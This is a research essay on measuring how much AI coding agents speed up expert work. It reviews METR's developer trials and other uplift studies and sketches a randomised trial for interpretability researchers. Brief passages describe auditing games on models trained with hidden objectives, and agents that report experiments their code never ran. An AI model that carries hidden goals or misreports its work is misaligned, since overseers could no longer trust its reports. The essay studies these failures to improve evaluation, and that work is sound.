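The developers listed tasks they already wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they chose their own tools, mostly Cursor (a code editor with a built-in AI agent) running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Between February and June 2025 they completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, which took an average of two hours each. METR paid them $150 an hour.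 They reported their active working hours and usually recorded their screens.

Finished work normally had to pass the project's own code review, with or without AI. This comes close to ensuring equal quality, which is necessary for time saved to count as a speedup.

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect of AI with the equation

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast)

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise, and the forecast is the developer's own estimate of the time needed without AI. Including the forecast adjusts for how hard each task was. The result was e^β = 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. As a speedup, that is 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the AI tasks also happened to have slightly longer forecasts (116 minutes against 106), so the adjusted figure is the fairer one.

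The confidence interval barely excludes a time saving, but several checks still found a slowdown. Screen recordings gave almost the same slowdown as the self-reported times. The developers broke the ban on AI in only 3 of the 54 recordings that the researchers checked for violations. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks, when they might still have been learning Cursor, made little difference.

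### Where the time went

The developers didn't have to use AI, so they could have avoided the slowdown by ignoring it. Becker and colleagues think the developers used it partly because they were too optimistic about how much it helped. The researchers examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including this one. The other four are that the developers knew their projects too well for AI to add much, the projects were large and complicated, AI's output was unreliable, and AI lacked knowledge the developers had never written down.

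Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor's AI proposed. Three-quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw away all the changes and solved it by hand. Under the earlier break-even rule, if developers wrote a replacement by hand for every change they rejected, AI would save time only if prompting, waiting and checking took less than 44% of the time needed to write the code by hand.

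In recordings of 44 AI-allowed tasks, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. For a task that takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, that is about 11 minutes of reviewing and 5 of waiting. Without either, the task would still take about 103 minutes. Visible checking time therefore accounts for only about half of the slowdown. The rest includes writing prompts and slightly more idle time, which together outweighed the time saved on coding and looking things up.

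Becker and colleagues found mixed or unclear evidence for nine explanations for the slowdown and evidence against six. One unclear explanation is that AI led developers to do more than the task required. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, but a difference that size could easily be chance (p = 0.16). Another is that developers lacked practice with Cursor. The only developer with more than 50 hours of experience in it was faster with AI, which is suggestive, but it is a single case. The researchers warn that they had too little data to test so many explanations separately.

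### Feeling faster while working more slowly

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were no more accurate. On average, 34 economists predicted a saving of 39%, and 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6), and AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they had expected it to help most. So they had some idea of where AI was more useful, but were wrong about whether it saved time overall.

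Domenic Denicola, one of the participants, gives a plausible account of how this happens in a post on his website, domenic.me. He is the only active maintainer of jsdom, a project of about a million lines that imitates most of a web browser. He did nine tasks with AI and ten without. Using AI to write many similar tests felt like a game of getting the agent to do everything with as little help as possible. He found this more fun than writing the tests himself, but he writes, "I don't think it was faster."

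The agent kept breaking the conventions of the project's existing tests, so he had to check its work continually and refine his instructions. Eventually it would write three or four good tests in a row, then go wrong again. In another task, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a constant that isn't in the web standard he was implementing. One batch of tests took him 4 hours and 20 minutes instead of the hour he had estimated. He points out that his estimates for tasks without AI were also wrong, in both directions, so the average over many tasks is better evidence than his own experience.

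Participants in the 2025 trial overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points, which makes later self-reports hard to interpret. The median respondent to METR's survey of technical workers reported a threefold speedup, which means taking 67% less time. If respondents overestimated by the same 40 points, the true saving would be about 27%, a speedup of 1.4. This shows only how much the answer could change, because there is little reason to expect the same error a year later with much better tools. The 2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that compares self-reports with an experiment on the same people.

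The survey contains two other signs of exaggeration. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

### The second experiment

METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (a speedup of 1.22), with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time (a speedup of 1.04), with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change,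 so AI may have made no difference for either group.

AI seems to have slowed the returning developers down at first and later sped them up, which is what we would expect if the tools had improved. But METR (2026) calls the data unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were the most likely to be missing from it.

Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another submitted tasks but completed none of those randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers also found it hard to time their tasks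 while agents were running.

Withholding a few tasks from a trial can change its result a lot. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on each. She also has two tasks that each take twenty hours by hand and two hours with AI. AI cuts her total from 56 hours to 18.4, a speedup of about 3. If she withholds the two long tasks, the trial measures a speedup of only about 1.1. However, she might never have done the long tasks without AI, in which case a speedup of 3 overstates how much time AI saved her.

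In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate how large the bias might be. TFD estimated that AI saved 6% of the time across the published data. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the others, and the developer who gained most saved 25%. When TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that these resembled the best cases in the data, the overall saving rose to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour large gains, but the method can't account for missing tasks unlike any in the data, such as those that take twenty hours by hand.

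METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. Based on conversations with participants, it also thinks AI was likely speeding up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers its experiment very weak evidence of the size of that increase.

### What METR has measured since

METR has published several estimates since February 2026, but none compares experts working with AI to experts working without it.

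The closest trial is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November. Participants each had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

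The pilot avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same task, and nobody has to work without AI. But it measures only the gain from one model to the next. Fable 5's total gain over working without AI is more than a factor of 1.8 if Opus 4.6 already made people faster, and less if Opus 4.6 slowed them down.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated AI's effect on output from the volume of code instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed that lines of code are as good and as concise as before 2025, which is doubtful because AI tends to write wordier code. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

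METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. Over the past year, Anthropic's models improved on benchmarks at about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

The difference between 12 and 1.9 doesn't show how much the staff exaggerated, because a company's progress also depends on computing power and on work that AI doesn't speed up. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called the staff's answers very weak evidence, because people had answered informal polls with little effort and because individual gains don't add up to the same gain for the company. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic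 in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of METR's reasoning.

### The trials that found gains

Several earlier trials found that AI helped programmers, in some cases a lot. In 2023, Peng and colleagues had freelance developers write a simple web server in JavaScript. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), those with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code, finished 56% faster than those without it (confidence interval 21% to 89%). The developers could see the tests their program had to pass, and AI models had probably seen many similar programs in training.

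In 2024, Paradis and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a more realistic task. Those with AI were about 21% faster, though *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that the result became less statistically significant after adjusting for other factors.

The largest trial, which Cui and colleagues reported in 2025, covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) gives the average gain as 26%, concentrated among junior developers. Senior developers who knew their code well had little or no measurable gain. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, and a developer can raise that number by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Extra code also may not lead to more finished software, according to a study by two Harvard researchers described in TechRadar's *AI agents are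 great at writing new code*.

| Trial | People | Work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | Freelance developers | One small, standard program | 56% faster |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | 96 Google engineers | One complex set task | About 21% faster |
| Cui and colleagues, 2025 | 4,867 company developers | Their usual work | 26% more output |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | 16 experts | Chosen tasks in their own projects | 19% more time |
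| METR, from August 2025 | 10 of the same experts | Chosen tasks in their own projects | 18% less time, unreliable |
| METR, from August 2025 | 47 other experienced developers | Chosen tasks in their own projects | 4% less time, unreliable |

The trials that found gains apparently used older models than the 2025 trial, so weaker models can't explain why the experts slowed down. The type of person and work seems to matter more. Peng and colleagues also found larger gains for less experienced developers, and Becker and colleagues cite the same pattern in studies of other occupations. But inexperience doesn't guarantee a gain. In a 2026 laboratory trial of 153 biology novices, 5.2% of those with AI finished the full set of procedures, compared with 6.6% of those without.

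### Would interpretability researchers be slower too?

Becker and colleagues caution against applying their result to other settings, and say it is consistent with substantial gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Interpretability research only partly resembles the developers' work.

**Expert knowledge** could make a speedup from AI either more or less likely. The developers slowed down more on the kinds of task they had done often. One of them said there was "no way" an agent could do better than the dedicated maintainer of a specialised part of the code. Another, using an unfamiliar tool, estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI. An interpretability researcher knows her methods as well as the developers knew their projects, so AI may add little when she repeats a familiar analysis. But the feature or circuit she studies is usually new to her, and sometimes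 the subject is too, as with the DNA sequences that Goodfire's agent recognised. AI is more likely to save her time there. She may lose that time during the review, because the less she knows about the subject, the more errors she will miss or have to investigate.

**Tacit context**, the unwritten knowledge people have about a project, makes a slowdown more likely. One developer said that AI behaved like a new contributor. Another said the model couldn't know that a particular line had to stay because of an old compatibility problem. In research, the equivalent is knowing which ideas have already failed, as Viet Nguyen did when he reviewed an agent's paper. An interpretability project a few months old has less of this history than software maintained for ten years, so the effect should be weaker. The researcher can also write some of it down for the agent, though that adds to the briefing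 time.

The strongest reason to expect a speedup is that much interpretability code runs a few times in a notebook and is never used again. A researcher can accept clumsy code there as long as it computes the right thing. By contrast, the developers spent time making AI's code fit the style and structure of a large project, because other people would have to maintain it for years. Denicola says that such things hardly matter in a new or throwaway project. This reason doesn't apply to code that many projects share, such as the software for training sparse autoencoders.

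**A lack of tests** makes a slowdown more likely, because the researcher has to check herself whether the code computes the right thing. Denicola's project is supposed to pass a public set of tests for web browsers, which reveal many mistakes automatically. In METR's pilot with Fable 5, people only had to time the script to see whether a change had helped. But if an agent switches off the wrong attention head in an interpretability experiment, the code may still run without errors and produce a believable number.

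METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), suggests that this difference matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly on tasks with a checkable answer but remained weaker on those that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. HyVE also had trouble designing good tests.

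**Interpretability research produces claims**, which also makes a slowdown more likely, at least for a researcher who checks her results. Unlike a program, which can be useful even if nobody understands how it works, an explanation of a circuit is useful only if it is true, and someone has to understand the evidence to know whether it is. Passing tests isn't enough. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites a case in which a physicist supervising a coding agent found that one of its calculations was physically invalid although it had passed the numerical tests. Someone who knew only how to program would probably have accepted it.

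An interpretability claim also has a less clear finishing point than a coding task. In METR's trial, developers normally stopped timing a task after another person had reviewed the code and the project had accepted it. An interpretability researcher usually decides for herself when an explanation is good enough. If AI gives her a fluent explanation, she may stop sooner than she would have without it, and a trial that measured only her time would count this as a speedup.

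An interpretability researcher would probably also find it harder than the developers did to judge how much time AI saves her. They had tests, reviewers and familiar code to help them catch the AI's mistakes, and they still believed they were faster when they were slower. If her agent reaches a wrong conclusion, she may not find out for months, if at all, and until then she will think it saved her time.

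## What would a controlled study of interpretability work look like?

Nobody seems to have published a study that randomly assigns interpretability tasks to be done with or without AI. Four searches of the preprint server arXiv and three of the wider web found none. They combined terms such as "randomised trial", "user study" and "uplift" (how much AI improves people's performance) with "interpretability" or "alignment research". The searches did not cover PubMed or news sites, and a laboratory could have run such a study privately. Several published studies come close, and together they contain most of the parts that a trial would need.

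### The nearest designs

Auditing games are the closest in subject matter. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and other people try to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues hid an objective in a model and had four teams with different access to the model look for it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Because the organisers had planted the objective, they could tell for certain which teams had found it. But the exercise compared levels of access to the model, not work with and without AI. With four teams and one hidden objective, it also couldn't separate the effect of access from the skill of the teams, and nobody can rerun it with people who now know the answer.

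Sheshadri and colleagues avoid that last problem by replacing the human auditors with an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which had a second model write varied texts for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders helped little. These results show which tools help an AI, but the experiment involved no people, so it didn't measure how much human time the tools save.

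The 56 models would still be useful in a human trial, but they vary in difficulty. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, and the groups differed only in how they had been trained. If the people with AI happened to get the easier models, the difference in difficulty would look like a benefit of AI. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses a similar method, says it is unclear whether a tool's benefit on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

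In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had people and agents work on the same problems. They paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour, for up to eight hours each, to propose training methods to reduce faults such as deception. On all seven faults that people worked on, the best method from agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 beat the best human idea. However, the agents could test and revise their methods, and the winner was the best of roughly 150, while the researchers never saw their ideas tested. The researchers could also use AI to search for papers and write up their ideas, so neither side worked without AI. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison. The study does show that specialists will sign up for a day's work at $150 an hour.

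At least one study, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), has timed people doing interpretability, though without an AI condition. Twenty-one people started a task that involved explaining two SAE features of an image model, one for tree branches and one for bodies of water, and marking where in a set of images each feature should be active. The task took them 25 minutes on average. This is over twelve minutes per feature, more than double the five minutes assumed earlier for writing a label, but it includes the marking.

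The best template comes from social science. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. The teams worked without AI, used ChatGPT as an assistant, or passed everything through ChatGPT. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published article, look for coding errors and suggest further checks. Some of the articles contained errors that the organisers had found earlier but not disclosed.

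| Teams | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT as an assistant | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| ChatGPT in the lead | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Teams with an AI assistant were not statistically significantly faster than teams without AI, and they found fewer than half as many major errors. Yet in later focus groups, people from the assisted teams said that AI had sped up their work. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the results are weak evidence about current agents. The teams recorded when they reached each result, but an interpretability trial would also need to measure how much time they spent checking ChatGPT's output.

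### Why nobody has run one

An interpretability trial needs experienced people, and there are few of them. Many will also refuse to give up AI, as METR found with programmers, one of whom compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. In 2024, Brodeur and colleagues recruited 288 researchers by offering co-authorship instead of pay, but giving up AI for a day was a smaller sacrifice then.

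Interpretability also has no agreed right answer. Haklay and colleagues point out that two equally valid explanations may differ in how abstract they are or how they frame the mechanism. One researcher may write that an attention head copies a name, and another that it moves information about the recipient to the end of the sentence. Without a way to judge whether both are correct, a trial can't establish which researcher finished first. Published circuits would provide an agreed answer, but the AI could recite it from memory, and some of the researchers would remember it too.

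Tasks are also hard to time when people do other work while an agent runs, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes.

### A trial with three arms

These obstacles are manageable if the trial is short, pays well and uses set tasks. Suppose that 24 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in interpretability, do six tasks each over two days. Three tasks are circuits with planted answers, and three are attribution graphs for prompts that nobody has published. Each researcher does one circuit and one graph in each of three conditions, in random order:

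- By hand, she may use the normal software and search engines but no language model.
- With AI and review, she briefs an agent, receives its report and code, and checks and corrects them before submitting an answer.
- With planted errors, she does the same, but the organisers have changed one claim in the agent's report before she sees it.

The organisers would hold every agent report for the same short time before passing it to the researcher, so that she can't tell from the delay whether they have altered it.

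To make a planted circuit, someone writes a short program, and a compiler turns it into a small network whose components carry out the program's steps. Further training then makes the network's weights look more like those of an ordinary model while each component keeps its job. Khan and colleagues used circuits made this way, with two components on average and ten at most. A person might explain the small ones in minutes, so the trial should use circuits with close to ten components. It should also use new programs, because the published ones may be in a recent model's training data. The organisers could ask the agent to explain each circuit before it runs any experiments, and drop the ones it explains correctly.

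Two judges would compare each answer with the program without knowing which condition the answer came from. Khan and colleagues also hid the source of each answer from their human judges.

The graphs have no program to compare with, so the researcher would have to test her explanation by making predictions. After submitting it, she predicts whether the model's answer will change in each of eight new experiments, such as suppressing a group of features or replacing a word in the prompt. The organisers choose and run experiments on which the obvious rival explanations disagree. If she needs at least seven correct predictions to pass, someone guessing would pass about 3.5% of the time. This test is still weaker than checking against a planted answer, since she might predict the model's behaviour well without understanding what causes it.

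With a pool of 12 circuits and 12 graphs, six researchers would attempt each task, two in each condition, so the trial could compare times on the same task across conditions. Becker and colleagues couldn't do this because each of their developers brought different work.

### What to time

The researcher would log her minutes as briefing, supervising, review, rework or waiting, and record her screen. Recording is worthwhile because it let Becker and colleagues see where developers' time went, after they labelled 143 hours of recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds. She would do no other work during the trial, and the organisers would report the speedup both with and without the waiting time. The true speedup for someone who does other tasks while waiting probably lies between the two, because switching between tasks slows work.

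The main outcome is the time to a correct finding. A wrong answer counts as an unfinished task, however quickly the researcher submitted it. This keeps quality equal across conditions, but some tasks then have no finishing time, and leaving them out would bias the comparison. Suppose the time limit is 120 minutes per task, and researchers solve nine tasks out of ten with AI, in an hour each, but only the five easiest by hand, in 50 minutes each. Averaging only the solved tasks makes working by hand look faster. Counting each failure as 120 minutes gives an average of 66 minutes with AI and 85 by hand, which is a fairer summary, though it depends on the time limit.

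Researchers running real trials also have to decide how to treat unfinished tasks. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports a randomized trial with three set design tasks, in which AI cut the average time by 20%. It models completion rates separately from completion times. Brodeur and colleagues plotted the share of teams that had succeeded by each minute, which includes the teams that failed without making up a completion time for them.

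### Why plant errors?

The agent will make its own mistakes in the second condition. The organisers can identify these on the planted circuits but mostly can't on the graphs, so without planted errors nobody would know what the reviewers had missed there. Good errors to plant are ones that agents have actually made, such as reporting an experiment that the code never ran, or describing a head's purpose correctly but getting wrong where it attends. With 48 planted errors, the trial could estimate the share that researchers catch to within about 14 percentage points if the true share is near the 63% calculated earlier for MechEvalAgent's human reviewers.

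Planted errors can also change how people behave. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) gave some participants a helpful AI, some a deceiving one, and a control group only the video. By the third round, people with the deceiving AI were 1.5% slower than the control group on short videos. On long videos they were 24.1% faster, a smaller gain than the helpful AI gave. The study suggests that some had grown suspicious and spent longer verifying.

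The same could happen in an interpretability trial. A researcher who catches a planted error in her first task may check everything afterwards more carefully than she would at work, which would make AI look slower in the ordinary review condition too. Randomising the order would show the organisers whether review times rise after a planted error. The first task each person does with AI also gives a small comparison that earlier planted errors can't have affected. The organisers should tell participants beforehand only that reports may contain errors, which is true of any agent's report, and explain the rest at the end.

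### How many tasks would it take?

METR's 2025 trial gives a rough idea of the size needed. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time with AI. On a log scale, where equal ratios are equal distances, that is from 0.020 to 0.329. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error was

(0.329 − 0.020) ÷ 3.92 = 0.079

Trials are usually designed to have 80% power, meaning that they detect a real effect of a given size four times out of five. This requires an effect of at least about 2.8 standard errors. With METR's 246 tasks, that is 0.22, which corresponds to a 20% saving of time, or a speedup of 1.25.

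The standard error also shows how much the times varied. If the tasks are independent and split evenly between two conditions, a standard error of 0.079 with 246 tasks implies a standard deviation of about 0.62 on the log scale. Even after adjusting for the forecasts, then, a task could easily take nearly twice as long as expected, or half as long. The number of tasks needed to detect a speedup *s* is

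*n* = 4 × 0.62² × 2.8² ÷ (ln *s*)² ≈ 12 ÷ (ln *s*)²

| True speedup | Time saved | Tasks needed, if times vary as in METR's trial | Tasks needed, if they vary half as much again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 1,320 | 2,970 |
| 1.25 | 20% | 241 | 542 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 73 | 164 |
| 2 | 50% | 25 | 56 |
| 3 | 67% | 10 | 22 |

If AI halves the time that interpretability tasks take, a speedup of 2, then a study of 25 tasks would probably be enough to show that AI helps, but not to measure the speedup precisely. A typical 95% interval for the speedup would run from about 1.2 to 3.3.

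The calculation assumes that researchers finish every task and follow the rules, and that interpretability tasks vary as much as METR's did. Nobody knows whether they vary that much. Giving several people the same task should reduce the variation, but researchers can spend an hour on a wrong path during an investigation, which may increase it.

It also assumes that every task is independent evidence, which isn't true when one person does several. If the trial randomly assigns each researcher to one condition for all her tasks, a fast researcher makes that condition look better on every task she does. The required number of tasks then grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tasks per person and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. With six tasks each and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2, so the 25 tasks become 50.

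If each researcher works in every condition, her general speed cancels out, but AI may still help some people more than others, as TFD estimated that it did in METR's later data. In the proposed trial, where each person does two tasks per condition, the standard error of the comparison between two conditions is

√((σ² + τ²) ÷ *J*)

where σ is the 0.62 from before, τ is the standard deviation of the benefit between people, and *J* is the number of people. With τ = 0.3, which is a guess, and 24 people, this comes to 0.14. The trial could then detect a speedup of about 1.5, and a true speedup of 2 would give an interval of roughly 1.5 to 2.6.

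Adding people helps more than giving the same people more tasks. If four researchers did all 144 tasks, the smallest speedup the trial could reliably detect would rise to about 1.7, because four people are too few to estimate well how much the benefit varies from person to person. If the true speedup were 1.2, even the trial with 24 people would have only about a one in four chance of detecting it.

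With limits of two hours for a circuit and three for a graph, each researcher would work at most 15 hours. Paying all 24 researchers $150 an hour would cost up to $54,000, and the organisers' time could easily cost more than that again. METR's 2025 trial must have cost about $74,000 in developers' pay, for 246 tasks of two hours each.

### Other ways to measure it

After its second experiment ran into trouble, METR listed six other ways to study productivity. The trial described here combines two of them, set tasks and short, intensive sessions with better pay. Both address the selection problem. With set tasks, researchers can't hold back the ones AI would help with most, and with short sessions, they give up AI for a few hours instead of for half of their work. The trial is less realistic, though, because a planted circuit is small and self-contained. The researcher also hasn't spent months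 on it, so she lacks the background knowledge that made METR's experts quick without AI.

A third option is to randomize people instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. This would suit long projects, where people can't forget what they learned from AI when they switch to working without it. But it needs more participants because of the clustering factor, and METR expects it to make people who like AI even less willing to join.

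METR's other three suggestions are observational data, questionnaires and evaluations of agents working alone. Records of agent sessions cover real projects and would show how often researchers correct an agent, but not how long the same work takes by hand. Questionnaires are inexpensive, but people badly overestimated their time savings in the one study where their answers could be checked. METR thinks careful wording and time-use records might make questionnaires useful. Evaluations measure how often an agent is right, but not how long a person needs to check whether it is.

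Another way to deal with participants' refusal to work without AI is to give AI to both groups. One planned trial in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments in advance, would give its control group feedback from a general-purpose AI and its treatment group a specialised set of research tools, and would follow both for 24 months. An interpretability version could compare Claude Code with a dedicated system such as HyVE. Participants would probably be easy to recruit, and the results would help people choose between the two tools, but they wouldn't show whether either is better than working by hand.

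Any trial also becomes outdated quickly. The models in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment were about two years old when the article came out. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, which documents remedies such as shared libraries of standard tasks and versioned testing software. A library for interpretability would have to keep its answers private or keep producing new circuits. Times for work done by hand should stay current longer than times with AI, so a later trial with a newer model could reuse some of the by-hand times.

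### Cheaper steps

A smaller version could start this year. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 clinical research coordinators each extracted information from one trial protocol by correcting a spreadsheet that AI had filled in, and from another by filling in an empty one. The median time was 60 minutes shorter with AI, a 40% saving. If 13 interpretability researchers each read one graph by hand and one with AI, in random order, the study could detect a speedup of about 2 times under the assumptions used above. Each person would need perhaps half a day. This could only be a first step, because without planted answers or judges it would measure time but not quality.

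Authors could also report how long they already spend checking AI work. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) has an unusually careful statement on AI use. It names the models, lists what the agents did, and explains that the authors fixed each experiment in advance, tested every analysis script on cases with known results, and reviewed every design and result. It omits how long the review took. If a few dozen interpretability papers added a sentence giving that time, researchers would have a distribution of review times to replace the single published average of 2.2 hours.

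*AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) reports a four- to sixfold reduction in effort. It compares the hours researchers spent working with the AI, including reviewing code, fixing errors and prompting again, with estimates of how long the work would take by hand. The paper cautions that these estimates come from the authors' memory of similar work, and that a defensible number would need a controlled study with independent participants.

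Writing down the estimate before starting each task, as METR's developers did, would have improved the baseline with almost no extra work. Doing a random fifth of the tasks by hand would be better still, provided the person doing them hasn't seen the AI's answers.

Laboratories can collect the same information from their staff. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies survey researchers about how many hours a week AI saves them on each kind of task, and suggest making the review of AI output a separate category. The answers would have the usual problems of self-reports, but researchers who have to state their reviewing hours separately may be less likely to forget them when they estimate how much time AI saves.
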